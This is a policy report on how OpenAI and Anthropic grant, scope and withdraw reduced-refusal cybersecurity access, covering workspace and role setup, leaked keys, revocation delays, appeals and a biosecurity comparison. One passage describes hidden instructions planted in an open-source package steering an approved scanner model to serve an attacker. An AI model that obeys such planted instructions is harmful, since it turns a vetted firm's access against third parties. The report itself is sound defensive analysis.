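| The request comes from the approved API organization | The developer works in another organization | No Daybreak switch in the settings, and ordinary refusals |
| The scanner has a named project | The scanner runs in the default project | No way to turn Daybreak on |
| An owner of the organization turns Blue on for that project | Someone who owns only the project tries to do it, or tests the change too soon | A setting they can't change, or refusals that stop after about 15 minutes |
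| The scanner uses a key from that project | The scanner still has its old project's key | Refusals, although the settings look right |
| The request names a model that Blue covers | The developer switches to GPT-6.2 Astra | Ordinary refusals from a model that otherwise works |
| The request includes the matching Daybreak setting | The developer leaves the setting out | On GPT-6.1 Terra and newer models, ordinary refusals |

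A developer can easily start in the wrong workspace. A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Managing projects and api keys does not seem to work* points out that every developer account comes with a personal organization and a default project.

Many of these mistakes look the same to the developer. According to OpenAI, a user may get a refusal, an error labeled "cyber_policy" or a notice that a fallback model handled the request. But an approved user with a correct setup can get any of these too, if the request goes beyond what OpenAI allows. A model's absence from the list of available models doesn't prove the setup is wrong either, because some models work before they appear there.

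OpenAI therefore recommends a direct test, in which the firm asks the model to write a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, and runs the exploit only on its own machine. If the model writes the exploit, the setup almost certainly works. A model with ordinary safeguards may decline and offer to write a program that detects the flaw instead. A single refusal is weaker evidence that something is wrong, since approved users still get some refusals.

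The firm's testers may reach the same models by signing in to Codex with their ChatGPT accounts. A company's ChatGPT workspace and its API organization have separate member lists, according to OpenAI's *I'm a member of my company's ChatGPT Enterprise workspace*. OpenAI's *Global Admin Console* describes a third list, for the "tenant" above both, and being on it gives a person access to neither. The firm has to turn Daybreak on separately for ChatGPT and the API, even though one approval covers both. In ChatGPT, a workspace owner turns Blue on for a role, and each tester then has to turn on a Daybreak switch in Codex. If a tester signs in to Codex with an API key instead, access depends on the key's project, so the same person can get help with one sign-in method and be refused with the other.

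People confuse ChatGPT with the API platform even when Daybreak isn't involved. In *Upgrading from trial to business plan is a mess*, a user complained that Codex seemed stuck on an old trial account after dozens of attempts to log out and back in. Someone replied that the page the user kept checking belonged to the API platform, which isn't connected to ChatGPT.

### The same scanner at Anthropic

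In Claude Console, Anthropic's site for developers, the scanner needs four things:

1. The firm's organization must have the grant. An administrator who opens a different organization won't find a grant to assign.
2. An administrator must assign the grant to a workspace. Anthropic doesn't allow the default workspace, which every organization has. If the chosen workspace breaks a rule, such as the limits on API keys, the Console marks it as inactive and shows which requirement it doesn't meet.
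3. The administrator must add the testers and the scanner's service account to the workspace. A tester the administrator forgets will keep getting ordinary refusals elsewhere.
4. The scanner's credential must work in that workspace. According to Anthropic's *Workspaces*, every request runs in exactly one workspace. Some keys always run in the same one, while others run in whichever workspace the request names.

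Error codes help diagnose some of these problems. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that a 401 error can mean an expired sign-in or a credential for the wrong workspace. A 404 error for a model can mean a wrong model name or a request sent to the default workspace. But if the scanner uses a model that is available without a grant, such as Opus, a request from the wrong workspace probably produces no error. The model answers with its usual safeguards, and the firm may conclude that Anthropic has approved less than it promised.

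Anthropic includes the ID of the workspace where the request ran in each successful response, which gives the firm a better way to find the mistake. If the scanner records that ID every night, the firm can see when its requests start going to the wrong workspace.

Working in the wrong workspace is easier to miss with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When employees sign in to it with their Console accounts, Anthropic puts them in a separate workspace that it creates automatically, with a new API key for each person. A tester from the firm's security workspace who signs in this way is therefore working outside the approved workspace. Assigning the grant to the Claude Code workspace as well would cover every employee who signs in this way. It would probably also fail for the higher tiers, which don't allow API keys.

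On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, the administrator attaches the grant to a custom role instead of a workspace. Anthropic's *Manage custom roles on Enterprise plans* explains that custom roles affect only members whose account type is "Custom", so adding a tester with the ordinary "User" type to the right group does nothing. Testers can also lose access later if the firm starts syncing accounts from its staff directory, because the next sync can change them back to "User" even if the grant is unchanged. The firm can prevent this by linking the testers' directory group to the "Custom" type.

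### One company, several organizations

A firm can also set everything up correctly in the wrong organization. In a September 2026 email that a customer posted online, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, Anthropic gave the ID of the one organization it had approved. It warned that the approval wouldn't carry over to a personal workspace or a newly created organization, and told the customer to compare IDs before reporting a mistaken refusal.

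A company may have other organizations besides its separate ones for Claude and Claude Console. Customers who sign up through Amazon Web Services (AWS) also set up an Anthropic organization, so a company with an approved organization could end up with another that has no grant.

To link a cloud account to the approved organization, a customer enters an identifier and then shows Anthropic that it controls the account:

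| Cloud company | What the customer enters | How the customer shows control |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A 12-digit account ID | Creates a verification role inside the account |
| Google | A project ID | Runs a command in the project |
| Microsoft | A subscription ID and a directory ID | Deploys a Claude model, then runs commands |

The evidence matters because an account ID isn't secret. If Anthropic accepted the ID alone, a typing error could give a stranger elevated access, and an approved firm could add somebody else's account. The check shows only that the applicant has enough control over the account to make the change, so an approved firm could still link an account it runs for a client.

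After linking, an administrator turns the tier on for that account. One AWS account may contain a dozen unrelated programs, while a company may create a Google Cloud project for just one. A firm whose AWS account also runs a customer product should put its security work in a separate account before turning on the tier. It can link up to ten accounts or projects and add one later without a new application.

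The grant can also be missing when a customer uses the model through another company's tool. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a developer of security apps complained that Claude Opus 4.8 had become almost unusable in Cursor because it blocked most prompts. Anthropic had told the developer to request access through Cursor, but Cursor didn't yet offer a way to do that and planned to start with enterprise customers. Anthropic has since introduced a process in which such a platform gives its customer a link for connecting their account, but the platform has to support it.

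### How the wrong people get access

In ChatGPT, the workspace default applies to everyone whose role doesn't override it. If the firm's manager turned on Daybreak in the default, all 40 employees could get elevated access, so OpenAI tells owners to keep it off there and turn it on only for particular roles.

Roles can also combine to give people access the firm didn't intend. Suppose the firm gives its incident-response group a role with elevated access, and later adds the office manager to the group to receive its alerts. The office manager now has elevated access too. Anthropic gives a member of several groups every permission from all their roles, and an administrator can't use one role to cancel a permission from another. *Codex CLI Enterprise Admin Setup* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the same approach at OpenAI, where the most permissive role applies. This makes roles easier to manage,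 but the administrator has to check all of a person's groups to know what they can do.

In Claude Console, every organization administrator automatically belongs to every workspace, and nobody can remove them without first changing their organization role. The firm's operations manager, as an administrator, therefore has the same access as the testers.

On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access covers everyone in the organization as soon as Anthropic approves it, so a firm that applied from the wrong Team organization would give it to that organization's whole staff. Because Team customers can't limit the grant to internal work, Anthropic tells them not to serve clients from an organization that has it unless they get separate approval. A firm that needs a narrower grant has to use Enterprise or the Console, where it can choose which roles or workspaces get access.

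Employees can also share access without changing any settings. A ChatGPT user can create a token for automated work in Codex. OpenAI's *Access tokens* warns that anyone with the token can start Codex as the person who created it, and advises against sharing one across unrelated teams. If a tester lent a token to the web team, the team's requests would come from the tester's identity, presumably with the tester's Daybreak access.

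### The confused deputy

Sometimes a program has elevated access for a good reason but uses it on behalf of someone who shouldn't have that access. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy. Hardy described a compiler, a program that turns code into software, which had permission to write to certain system files so it could record its own usage. A user asked it to save some output under the name of the billing file. The user wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so it overwrote the company's billing records.

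AWS warns its customers about a modern version of this problem. Suppose a company called CostWatch analyzes its clients' cloud spending. Each client creates a role in its own AWS account that CostWatch can use, then gives CostWatch the role's name. A dishonest client could sign up and give the name of another client's role. CostWatch has permission to use that role, so it would fetch the victim's data and show it to the dishonest client. AWS would treat the request as valid because it comes from a company that the victim trusts.

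AWS's remedy is an "external ID", a unique value that CostWatch assigns to each client. The client sets its role to accept only requests that include its ID. When CostWatch works for the dishonest client, it sends that client's ID, so AWS blocks it from using the victim's role. This lets AWS check whom CostWatch is working for as well as who is calling. The ID doesn't have to be secret, because CostWatch chooses which one to send.

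The example firm could create a confused deputy if a developer adds a support chatbot to its website and reuses the scanner's credential to save time. Visitors' questions would then reach the model from a project with reduced refusals. A visitor who asks how to break into a particular kind of server might get an answer the model would normally refuse to give. The provider has vetted the firm that owns the chatbot, but not the visitor making the request.

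The simplest remedy is to give the chatbot a project without the grant, so that it has no special access to misuse. OpenAI's request setting also gives some protection. On older models, a program in an enabled project that omits the setting can get the highest level of Daybreak available to it. From GPT-6.1 Terra onward, OpenAI applies standard safeguards unless the program requests Daybreak. A chatbot put in the wrong project by accident is therefore less dangerous on newer models, unless the developer also copied the line of code that requests Daybreak.

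Separate projects don't help when the approved program reads material from outsiders. The nightly scanner might examine an open-source package in which an attacker has hidden instructions for the model. If the model followed them, it would be using the firm's access for the attacker from within the approved project. The firm can reduce the harm by limiting what the scanner can do, for instance by letting it read code and write a report but not connect to other systems.

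### From a separate organization to a separate project

During 2026, OpenAI stopped asking every customer to reserve a whole organization for security work and let many use a project inside their main organization instead. In June, it told customers who wanted to give only certain employees access to set up a separate organization or workspace with its help. By August, it had introduced controls for individual projects, and its *Daybreak* help collection now lists a guide to consolidating organizations.

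The two designs protect against different mistakes:

| | Separate organization | Project in the main organization |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of using a customer product's key | The request goes to an organization without Daybreak | The request goes to a project without Daybreak, if the settings are right |
| Who can turn Daybreak on for a customer product by mistake | Nobody, if the product's organization has no approval | Any owner of the organization |
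| Extra work for the firm | A second set of members, bills and settings | One more project to maintain |

Cloud practice favors a separate organization for high-stakes work. AWS advises customers to put work with different security needs in different accounts, because people and programs in one account can't access another unless somebody deliberately allows it. An administrator's mistake in one account is then less likely to affect the others.

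But a second organization takes effort to maintain, and a busy firm may neglect it. Staff may keep working in their usual organization, get refusals, and ask for the grant there too. A separate project is probably enough for the 40-person firm if the firm has no products for outsiders. A company with a large public service and several owners has more to lose from one wrong switch, so it has a better reason to keep a dedicated organization.

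Moving between the designs was itself risky. In August, OpenAI said some organization-wide access might continue while customers migrated. An owner who turned Daybreak on for one project could have assumed that the others had ordinary safeguards when some still had the old access. OpenAI referred customers to their approval notices for the exact limits.

### Correcting a mismatch without widening access

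When testers complain about refusals, the administrator may be tempted to turn on the grant in more and more workspaces until the complaints stop. This lets the testers work, but it also gives access to everyone else in those workspaces, and nobody has a reason to report the extra access.

OpenAI recommends that a firm stop testing in the wrong place, write down its current and intended setups, and have an owner check the settings for the intended one. The firm should then wait for any change to take effect, which can take 15 minutes, and repeat the test with the same model. It also has to decide whether to remove the old access, and OpenAI advises treating the new setup as unfinished until any pending removal is complete. At Anthropic, a firm whose approval is on the wrong organization can apply again from the right one or ask its account team for help. It should also detach the unwanted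 grant from any workspace or role that still has it.

This caution follows the principle of least privilege, which means giving each person and program only the access their work requires. Anthropic applies it by advising customers with several tiers to keep each grant in its own workspace, role or cloud account. In the example firm, the six testers would have Red Team Access, other technical staff who do security work would have Defense Access, and office staff would have neither.

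The nightly scanner only looks for flaws in the firm's own code, so Defense Access is enough for it too, in its own workspace. In the original example, it shared a workspace with the testers. If the firm had separated them, the contractor who copied the scanner's key would have got help with defensive work but should have met the usual refusals when asking for exploits against another company.

A firm can use the React test that OpenAI suggests to check that access works only where it should. A tester first runs it in the approved project, where the model should write the exploit. The tester then sends the same request from the website's project and from an ordinary employee's account, where the model should refuse. Repeating each request a few times is sensible because the model's answers may vary. If the model writes the exploit for the ordinary employee, the firm has found an error that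 no one was likely to report.

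## When trust is withdrawn, what stops working, and for whom?

When a firm finds that the wrong person has elevated access, the effect of withdrawing it depends on reach and delay. Reach is which people and programs lose access. Delay is the time between the decision to withdraw access and the last request the model answers with reduced safeguards.

How much stops working depends on where trust is withdrawn. Deleting the scanner key that the contractor copied would stop both the contractor and the nightly scan. Removing the contractor from the workspace would affect only that person, but the copied key would keep working. Switching off the workspace's grant would stop the contractor, the scanner and all six testers. If the provider banned the whole company, even the office staff would lose the ordinary model they use to write emails.

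The delay in withdrawing trust is counted from the decision to withdraw it, but much of the damage may happen before that decision. The contractor used the key over a weekend, so even a system that could cancel it in one second would have made no difference until somebody looked at the log.

### How cloud systems take access away

Deleting an API key disables every copy of it, including copies the owner doesn't know about. OpenAI tells customers who suspect a leak to delete their keys, log out of all sessions and contact Support. It also lets customers track usage by key if they create a separate one for each team or product. Deleting one of these keys doesn't stop programs that use the others.

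A short-lived token can be harder to cancel, because a service can check its signature and expiry time without looking it up in a central list. When an administrator archives a federation rule, which lets a program obtain tokens, Anthropic immediately stops issuing new tokens under it, but existing ones work until they expire, according to Anthropic's *Archive Federation Rule*. This delay hardly matters if tokens last ten minutes, but if the firm chose the one-day maximum, a thief might keep using a token for almost 24 hours after the rule is archived.

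AWS partly solves this by letting an administrator reject every session of a role that began before a chosen time. Everyone who was using the role, including innocent colleagues, then has to start a new session. A thief can start one too if the way they first got in still works.

Browser and app sessions can last for weeks. Anthropic says the desktop app in its edition for government agencies asks for a new sign-in after 30 days if no other limit ends the session first. Anthropic's *User management* says an administrator on the Enterprise plan can sign a member out on every device. This also cancels the tokens that apps hold for the organization, almost always immediately and within an hour at most.

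API keys keep working after this sign-out, and so do tasks running on Anthropic's servers, which can get new credentials without the person. The employer might not expect the sign-out to also end the person's sessions on a personal plan and in any other organization, but it does because sessions belong to their whole Claude account. The person can sign back in right away, so the sign-out is useful when someone loses a laptop but doesn't keep out someone who wants to get back in.

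To do that, a large company usually removes the person from its staff directory, which is software that lists employees and the services each may use. The directory then copies the change to other companies' systems using a standard called SCIM. Anthropic checks for changes every minute and usually finishes within minutes, though a sync can take several hours when traffic is heavy. Most directories sync with OpenAI every 30 to 40 minutes, though some, such as Okta's, sync immediately. Customers can't force a sync, according to OpenAI's *SCIM Integration FAQ*. ChatGPT and the API need separate directory connections, so a company that has set up only one must remove people from the other by hand.

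Disabling an employee's directory account does less than removing their access to the AI service. With Anthropic, it stops new sign-ins but leaves the person on the member list, and with OpenAI, the person may still be assigned to ChatGPT. If someone is removed from the service but the directory is left unchanged, either company's directory connection may add them back automatically.

A directory sync can also remove too many people. When a company links its directory groups to roles in its Anthropic organization, any member it forgets to put in a group loses their place in that organization. Before administrators run a sync, Anthropic shows them a preview and warns them if the sync would remove an unusually large share of members.

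### Sending a warning to other systems

In a newer approach, one system warns others as soon as something changes. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online sign-in, approved final versions of three specifications for this. The Shared Signals Framework defines how two systems set up a channel and exchange signed messages. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines some of those messages, such as those reporting that a session has ended, a credential has changed or a computer no longer meets the company's rules. The RISC Profile covers warnings about a whole account, such as a service disabling it.

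Suppose the security firm's sign-in service and its AI provider both supported CAEP. When the manager ended a tester's session, the sign-in service would send a signed message identifying the tester and the session. The provider would check the signature, find the matching session and close it, probably within seconds.

However, the standard lets the recipient decide how to respond, so the provider has to choose to act. A message about a person also does nothing about a copied API key unless the provider knows the key belongs to that person. OpenAI's and Anthropic's instructions for connecting a directory cover SCIM but don't mention shared signals.

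Microsoft has used a similar method in Entra ID for several years. It says a warning can take up to 15 minutes to take effect. Microsoft can cancel these sessions early, so it lets their tokens last up to 28 hours, and apps renew them less often. However, a lost or ignored warning could leave a stolen token working for a day, whereas a ten-minute token expires even if no warning arrives.

### A tester leaves at noon

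Suppose one of the firm's six testers leaves for a competitor at noon on a Friday. The operations manager removes the tester from the directory group for the AI service and does nothing else. What the tester can still use depends on how the firm set up its access:

| What the tester has | 12:05 p.m. | 1:00 p.m. | The next Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| An individual grant on a personal account | Works | Works | Works |
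| A copy of a shared workspace key with no expiry date | Works | Works | Works |
| A copy of a shared seven-day key created that Wednesday | Works | Works | Expired on Wednesday |
| A role at Anthropic that depends on the directory | Probably gone | Gone, unless the sync is running hours late | Gone |
| A role at OpenAI that depends on a directory with a 40-minute sync | May still work | Gone | Gone |
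| A copy of a ten-minute token issued at 11:58 a.m. | Works until 12:08 | Expired | Expired |

The directory rows are correct only if removing the tester also ends any session they left open. In case it doesn't, the manager could also sign the tester out everywhere.

The firm can't cancel the personal grant, because the provider gave it to the tester, who could now use it against the firm's clients.

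The shared key is more dangerous because its requests will still appear in the log as the firm's. If the manager deleted the key before finding every program that uses it and giving each a new credential, the firm's own work would stop. A manager who isn't sure which programs use the key may put off deleting it until Monday.

Keys that belong to a person have the opposite problem, because they can stop working while a program still depends on them. According to Anthropic's *Admin API*, a personal key stops working when its owner leaves the organization, while a service account's key works until an administrator archives the account. OpenAI's technical documentation makes the same distinction in *Project service accounts*. In *Rejected authorization due to no access to organization*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer traced a sudden error in a program to a key created by a colleague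 who had since been removed from the organization.

The ten-minute token belongs to the scanner, so the nightly scan continues after the tester leaves, as it should. The copied token expires within minutes. But, like the contractor, the tester could still misuse the scanner by changing its code, perhaps through a code-hosting account that is still open. The firm has to close that account as well.

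Administrators are harder to remove than testers. The Admin API, which lets a company's own software manage its members, can't remove administrators, so someone has to do it in the settings. An Admin API key also keeps working after the person who created it leaves. If the operations manager left with a copy, they could still sign former colleagues out or change who belongs to which group, depending on the key's permissions.

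### How OpenAI withdraws an individual's approval

An individual who turns off Advanced Account Security, or no longer has a qualifying hardware key on the account, can lose Daybreak approval but keeps their ChatGPT account and old conversations. To regain approval, they have to correct the settings, repeat the identity check and submit a new application.

OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* explains that turning the protection off brings back passwords and account recovery by email. A thief who controlled the owner's email could have taken over the account in the meantime. A new identity check gives OpenAI evidence that the approved person is still in control, though requiring one looks harsh for somebody who changed a setting by mistake.

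A user who loses every way of signing in can enter a recovery key, a code saved during setup, but must then wait 48 hours to finish recovery. The wait presumably gives the real owner time to react if somebody else has the recovery key. Starting recovery doesn't remove the Daybreak approval, but an independent researcher who loses their only devices on Friday evening can't get back in before Sunday evening, even if they are helping a hospital contain an attack that weekend. A second hardware key kept somewhere else would avoid the wait.

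People can also lose approval for reasons unrelated to security. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user reported losing access in July 2026 only because their paid plan had lapsed. Support later said it couldn't override a new verification result. An employer could also cause a problem, because Advanced Account Security may turn off if a company starts managing the account.

OpenAI's verification error affected people who had done nothing to cause it. Users in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* reported that their Daybreak Blue access vanished around August 19, 2026, and several said they had received no warning. OpenAI then posted that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users" and that it had emailed them instructions for verifying again.

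Some users couldn't regain access. One, who had held Blue for more than a month, followed the instructions and was told they were ineligible. Another said that OpenAI blocked the verification page after three failed attempts. These complaints are unconfirmed and come from a forum where people go when something has failed, so they don't show how many users regained access without trouble. The faulty process may also have approved some people who didn't qualify, in which case some of the later refusals were correct. OpenAI called the withdrawal its own error but didn't say what had gone wrong, so users who were refused couldn't tell whether they had ever qualified.

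### Why one extra user can stop a whole team

A team can lose elevated access by exceeding Anthropic's seat limit, even if nobody has misused a model. Suppose a large bank has Red Team Access with 70 testers and five administrators, which fills all 75 seats. During an incident, it makes a night-shift manager an administrator so that someone can change settings after hours. The bank now has 76 users, so every workspace loses its elevated access until the number falls back to 75.

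The rule is easy to enforce and gives the bank a strong reason to keep its list short. Anthropic restores access once the organization is back within the limit, without a new application. But 75 approved people lose access because of one addition. Anthropic can't easily exclude only the new administrator, because administrators automatically belong to every workspace. It could block the promotion until a seat was free, or give the bank a day to get back within the limit. Until Anthropic makes one of these changes, a company near the limit should keep a few seats empty.

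### Who can ask for a review?

OpenAI and Anthropic offer ways to try again, but neither describes an independent appeal for someone who loses elevated access. OpenAI allows another identity check if the verification page offers one. Its Support staff can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it. If the withdrawal notice concerns a policy decision, the user has to follow the instructions in the notice.

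Under its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days. It also reserves the right to "review, narrow, or withdraw" access in its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The program's help page doesn't say how an organization can challenge that decision. Reapplying is a poor substitute for an appeal, because better proof of a firm's accreditation doesn't rebut an accusation that one of its testers attacked somebody.

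People who lose their whole Anthropic account can appeal. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* directs them to sign in with the banned account and fill out a form, and the safeguards team can investigate the appeal.

In April 2026, Pato Molina, the technology chief of Belo, an Argentine financial company with no elevated access, said that Anthropic had shut down more than 60 of the company's accounts without warning. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude shut down firm without explanation, claims CTO, and issues warning* reports that Anthropic cited policy violations but didn't specify them. Molina complained that the only way to appeal was a Google Form, and other users told him they had been filling out the same form for months without success. Anthropic later restored Belo's accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* describes the suspension as an apparent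 false positive, probably from an automated system.

A useful appeal would give the customer enough information to respond. In the contractor's case, the provider could send the firm the time of the weekend requests, the workspace and the last few characters of the key. The firm could then identify the contractor from its own records, and the provider wouldn't have to reveal how it detected the attack. The provider might reasonably withhold even these details if it suspected the firm's managers, who could use them to invent an explanation.

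### Chip plants with 120 days' notice

Export regulators can withdraw trust more slowly. On September 2, 2025, BIS published its decision to end Validated End-User status for Samsung's chip plant in Xi'an, SK Hynix's in Wuxi and a plant in Dalian that SK Hynix had bought from Intel. The change took effect 120 days later, on December 31. TSMC's plant in Nanjing lost the same status that day.

BIS described the companies' status as a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage. It didn't accuse the status holders of diverting anything. It said it would license the equipment the plants needed to keep operating, but not equipment to expand capacity or upgrade their technology. BIS expected the change to produce about 1,000 more license applications a year.

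The companies used the notice to negotiate. At the end of December, Reuters reported that the United States had given Samsung and SK Hynix annual licenses covering 2026, and TSMC announced a similar license for Nanjing on January 1. The plants kept running, but the companies now have to renew their approvals each year, whereas the earlier ones had no expiry date. Each renewal gives the government an opportunity to change its terms.

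The plants also kept the machines they already had. An AI customer doesn't have a copy of the model, so losing access without notice can stop its work at once. In June 2026, the government's order to Anthropic took effect immediately, and users around the world lost two models that evening.

Advance notice makes sense when a provider changes its rules or reconsiders a whole class of customers. Anthropic, for instance, announced ahead of time that static keys for Defense Access would end on December 15. Notice makes much less sense when a provider suspects an attack, because an attacker given 120 days' warning could use that time to finish.

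### Coming back under a new name

A ban has little effect if the same person can return the next morning. An administrator can replace a deleted key or workspace in a minute. If the provider doesn't check identity, opening a new account takes little more than an email address and a payment method. Anthropic's experience with distillation shows how quickly a network can replace thousands of accounts.

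Registering a new company is easy, but meeting Anthropic's conditions for Red Team Access is harder. A banned owner might avoid the one-year wait for small firms by buying an older firm or working through a front company. The owner's staff could also move to a genuine firm that already has access.

A person's identity is the hardest to replace after a ban, because the face search described earlier can recognize the person under a new name or employer. They can still recruit a friend to pass the check, but they need a new friend after every ban, and any of these friends could report them.

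So even when a company holds the grant, a provider should record a ban against the individual responsible, if it knows who that is, and not against everyone who worked at the firm. The six testers did nothing wrong when the contractor copied the key, and a ban that followed them to their next jobs could do more harm than the original suspension. The provider therefore has to record what each person did, which it can't do if its logs show only a shared key.

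Systems that look for returning users can also block honest people who need a new account. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user who had held access since April reported that their work email didn't qualify for Advanced Account Security. OpenAI Support suggested a personal address. The user opened a new account and passed the identity check, but then got a message that they couldn't be verified or were ineligible. They received no explanation, but OpenAI's system may have treated them as someone trying to verify twice. A provider could avoid this by letting approved users transfer their access while signed in to both accounts.

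### How much should a provider cut off?

When a provider sees an attack coming from an approved firm, it may not know whether the cause is a stolen key, a dishonest tester or a dishonest company. If it deletes one key and the attacker has two, the attack continues. Suspending the whole firm is safer for potential victims. Speed also matters more as models get better at working without supervision, because an attacker can do more in an hour.

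Suspending a whole firm harms colleagues and clients. It is worthwhile if the chance that it would stop an attack a narrower step would miss, multiplied by the damage that attack would do in an hour, is greater than the hourly harm of suspending everyone else.

As a made-up example, suppose the attack would cost its victims $500,000 an hour. If suspending the firm would interrupt six testers' ordinary afternoon of work, at a total cost of $1,000 an hour, the provider should suspend it if p is above 0.2%. If the firm is instead helping a hospital remove an intruder, and each hour without the model costs the hospital $100,000, the provider should suspend it only if p is above 20%.

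The provider can't see which of these situations the firm is in. It could find out by calling, so each organization with offensive access should name a security contact who answers at any hour. Anthropic already asks for a security contact when a firm applies to serve outside customers. If an attack is under way, the provider could suspend access first, then restore it one person at a time as the contact accounts for them. The provider would need its own staff on duty over the weekend, since the contact can't help if nobody reviews the case until Monday.

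Anthropic could instead withdraw Red Team Access and leave Defense Access in place. The firm could still analyze malware and trace the intruder, but the model would refuse to write new exploits. An attacker with a stolen credential would also keep some help, but much less of what they wanted. If Anthropic had reason to think the firm itself was dishonest, it would have to withdraw both kinds of access.

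A firm can also prepare for a mistaken suspension. After Belo lost its accounts, Molina advised against depending on one supplier. For a security firm, that means getting approval from a second provider in advance, because even Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is too slow during a break-in.

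## Can several entities carry trust together, and at what cost?

A provider could require both a company and the person doing the work to pass its checks. It can't easily withdraw trust from one tester if it has approved only the company, and it learns little about whether anybody authorized the work if it has approved only the person. OpenAI and Anthropic already combine some checks, such as an ID with a hardware key, or a company review with a limit on users. Since the early 2000s, US law has required a stricter combination for "select agents and toxins", which include Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The government considers these a potentially severe threat to people, animals or plants.

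### Four approvals for one freezer

Suppose a private university wants a young researcher to study anthrax. The regulations, as published in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, require approval of the institution and of several people:

1. The university registers with the government. Its certificate lasts up to three years and covers one physical location, the pathogens it lists and specific activities.
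2. The university itself and the people who control it pass a security risk assessment, which is a background check by the Justice Department. These people include the managers responsible for the pathogens. In a company, they also include anyone who owns at least half. Public universities and government agencies are exempt from this step.
3. The university names a Responsible Official, who passes the same assessment and has authority to act for the institution. This person must be physically present at the site and ensure that someone inspects every registered room each year.
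4. The researcher passes an individual assessment and has suitable training or experience.

The researcher can't start until all four are in place. The rules also define access broadly, so anyone who could take a sample from the freezer has access, even if they never open it. By the same logic, an AI provider should vet every administrator who could add themselves to a privileged workspace. Anthropic counts these administrators toward its user limits but leaves the vetting to their employer.

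Approved researchers may not share keycards or passwords. Cleaners and repair workers without approval need a continuous escort if they could reach the pathogens. Under a similar rule, the contractor who fixed the security firm's scanner would have worked beside an approved tester, who might have noticed the contractor copying the API key.

Institutions that hold the most dangerous pathogens, called Tier 1, must also judge whether each person is suitable before giving them access, and must keep monitoring them afterward. Colleagues have to report anything that might make someone unsafe to work with. People who work unescorted with smallpox virus also need a Top Secret clearance.

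Separate approvals let the government withdraw trust from one researcher while the rest of the laboratory keeps working. If it revokes the university's certificate, everyone must stop immediately. The university can appeal, but the revocation stays in force during the appeal.

A researcher's approval is also tied to their employer. eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* lets a researcher who wants to visit another laboratory ask the government to share their approval with that laboratory for a limited time. If the home institution ends the researcher's access, its Responsible Official must immediately tell the host laboratory's official. An individual grant from an AI provider has no such link to an employer.

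### What inspectors found

The Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces these rules, oversaw 230 institutions in 2024 and had 8,902 active security risk assessments. It denied access to 18 people that year. Its summary doesn't include the number of applicants, so we can't calculate a denial rate. We also can't tell how many of the 18 denials were mistakes.

The program conducted 196 inspections, or about 85 for every 100 institutions. That rate is far higher than for the export checks described earlier, and an AI provider with a few hundred approved organizations could in principle match it. However, the results can take weeks. The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) reported that inspectors finished 88% of their 2025 reports within 30 business days, in a year when government funding lapsed for 43 days.

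Institutions reported no thefts and nine losses in 2024. Eight of the losses were errors in their records, and they recovered the missing material in the ninth case. None of the 273 reported releases caused illness or spread outside a laboratory. The program revoked no registrations and shared 14 security matters with the FBI.

These results are good, but they depend partly on institutions reporting their own problems. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, raised that concern in its 2009 report *High-Containment Laboratories*. It also found that nobody had evaluated the cost or effectiveness of the programs that monitor the reliability of laboratory staff. Thefts of pathogens were probably also rare before the rules, so a year without one is weak evidence that the background checks work.

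*High-Containment Laboratories* (GAO, 2017) found that the program wasn't fully independent of the laboratories it inspected. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a branch of the Agriculture Department run the program, and both have laboratories of their own. Some experts also worried that inspectors weren't concentrating on the riskiest work. The agencies have since carried out all 11 of the GAO's recommendations. Each now leads inspections of the other's laboratories, and they schedule inspections using scores for risk and past compliance.

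The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General reported that the FBI unit responsible for the background checks had problems processing them while the system was being phased in. The unit then reduced its backlog, and the inspector general judged its management controls effective.

The best-known failures had little to do with identity. In 2014, CDC scientists failed to kill anthrax bacteria properly before sending them to less secure laboratories, and more than 80 people may have been exposed. Scientific American reports that a US Army laboratory also mistakenly shipped live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories worldwide. The people and institutions involved were allowed to handle anthrax, and more passport or background checks wouldn't have detected the live bacteria. Similarly, an approved tester can mistype a network address and attack the wrong company.

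### What the rules cost laboratories

The paperwork is modest on average. In 2024, the CDC estimated that it would take 3,504 hours a year in total, or about 15 hours per institution. WorkTraining's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting for Discovered Select* describes a later proposal that would add a form for pathogens a laboratory finds unexpectedly and raise the total to 8,919 hours. These estimates cover forms and records, but not guards, locks, alarms or the time researchers lose waiting for approval.

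The effect on research may be much larger. Elizabeth Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared publications before and after Congress tightened the law in 2001 and 2002. Scientists published an average of 17 papers on anthrax per $1 million of funding before 2002 and three afterward, according to The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. The team estimated that the cost of research on select agents had risen two- to fivefold, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show That the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism*.

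The laws probably don't explain the whole drop. The government also spent heavily on this research after the anthrax letters of 2001, and a new laboratory can spend millions of dollars before it produces a paper. The same study found that more people were working on anthrax and Ebola after 2002, so the rules didn't drive scientists out of the field overall. But even half of the estimated effect would be a large loss.

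In a 2010 executive order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, the government acknowledged concerns that the cost and complexity of the rules could discourage legitimate research. It told officials to identify the pathogens with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, which became Tier 1. AI providers can similarly require several approvals only for the most dangerous work.

### Proposals for graded access to AI

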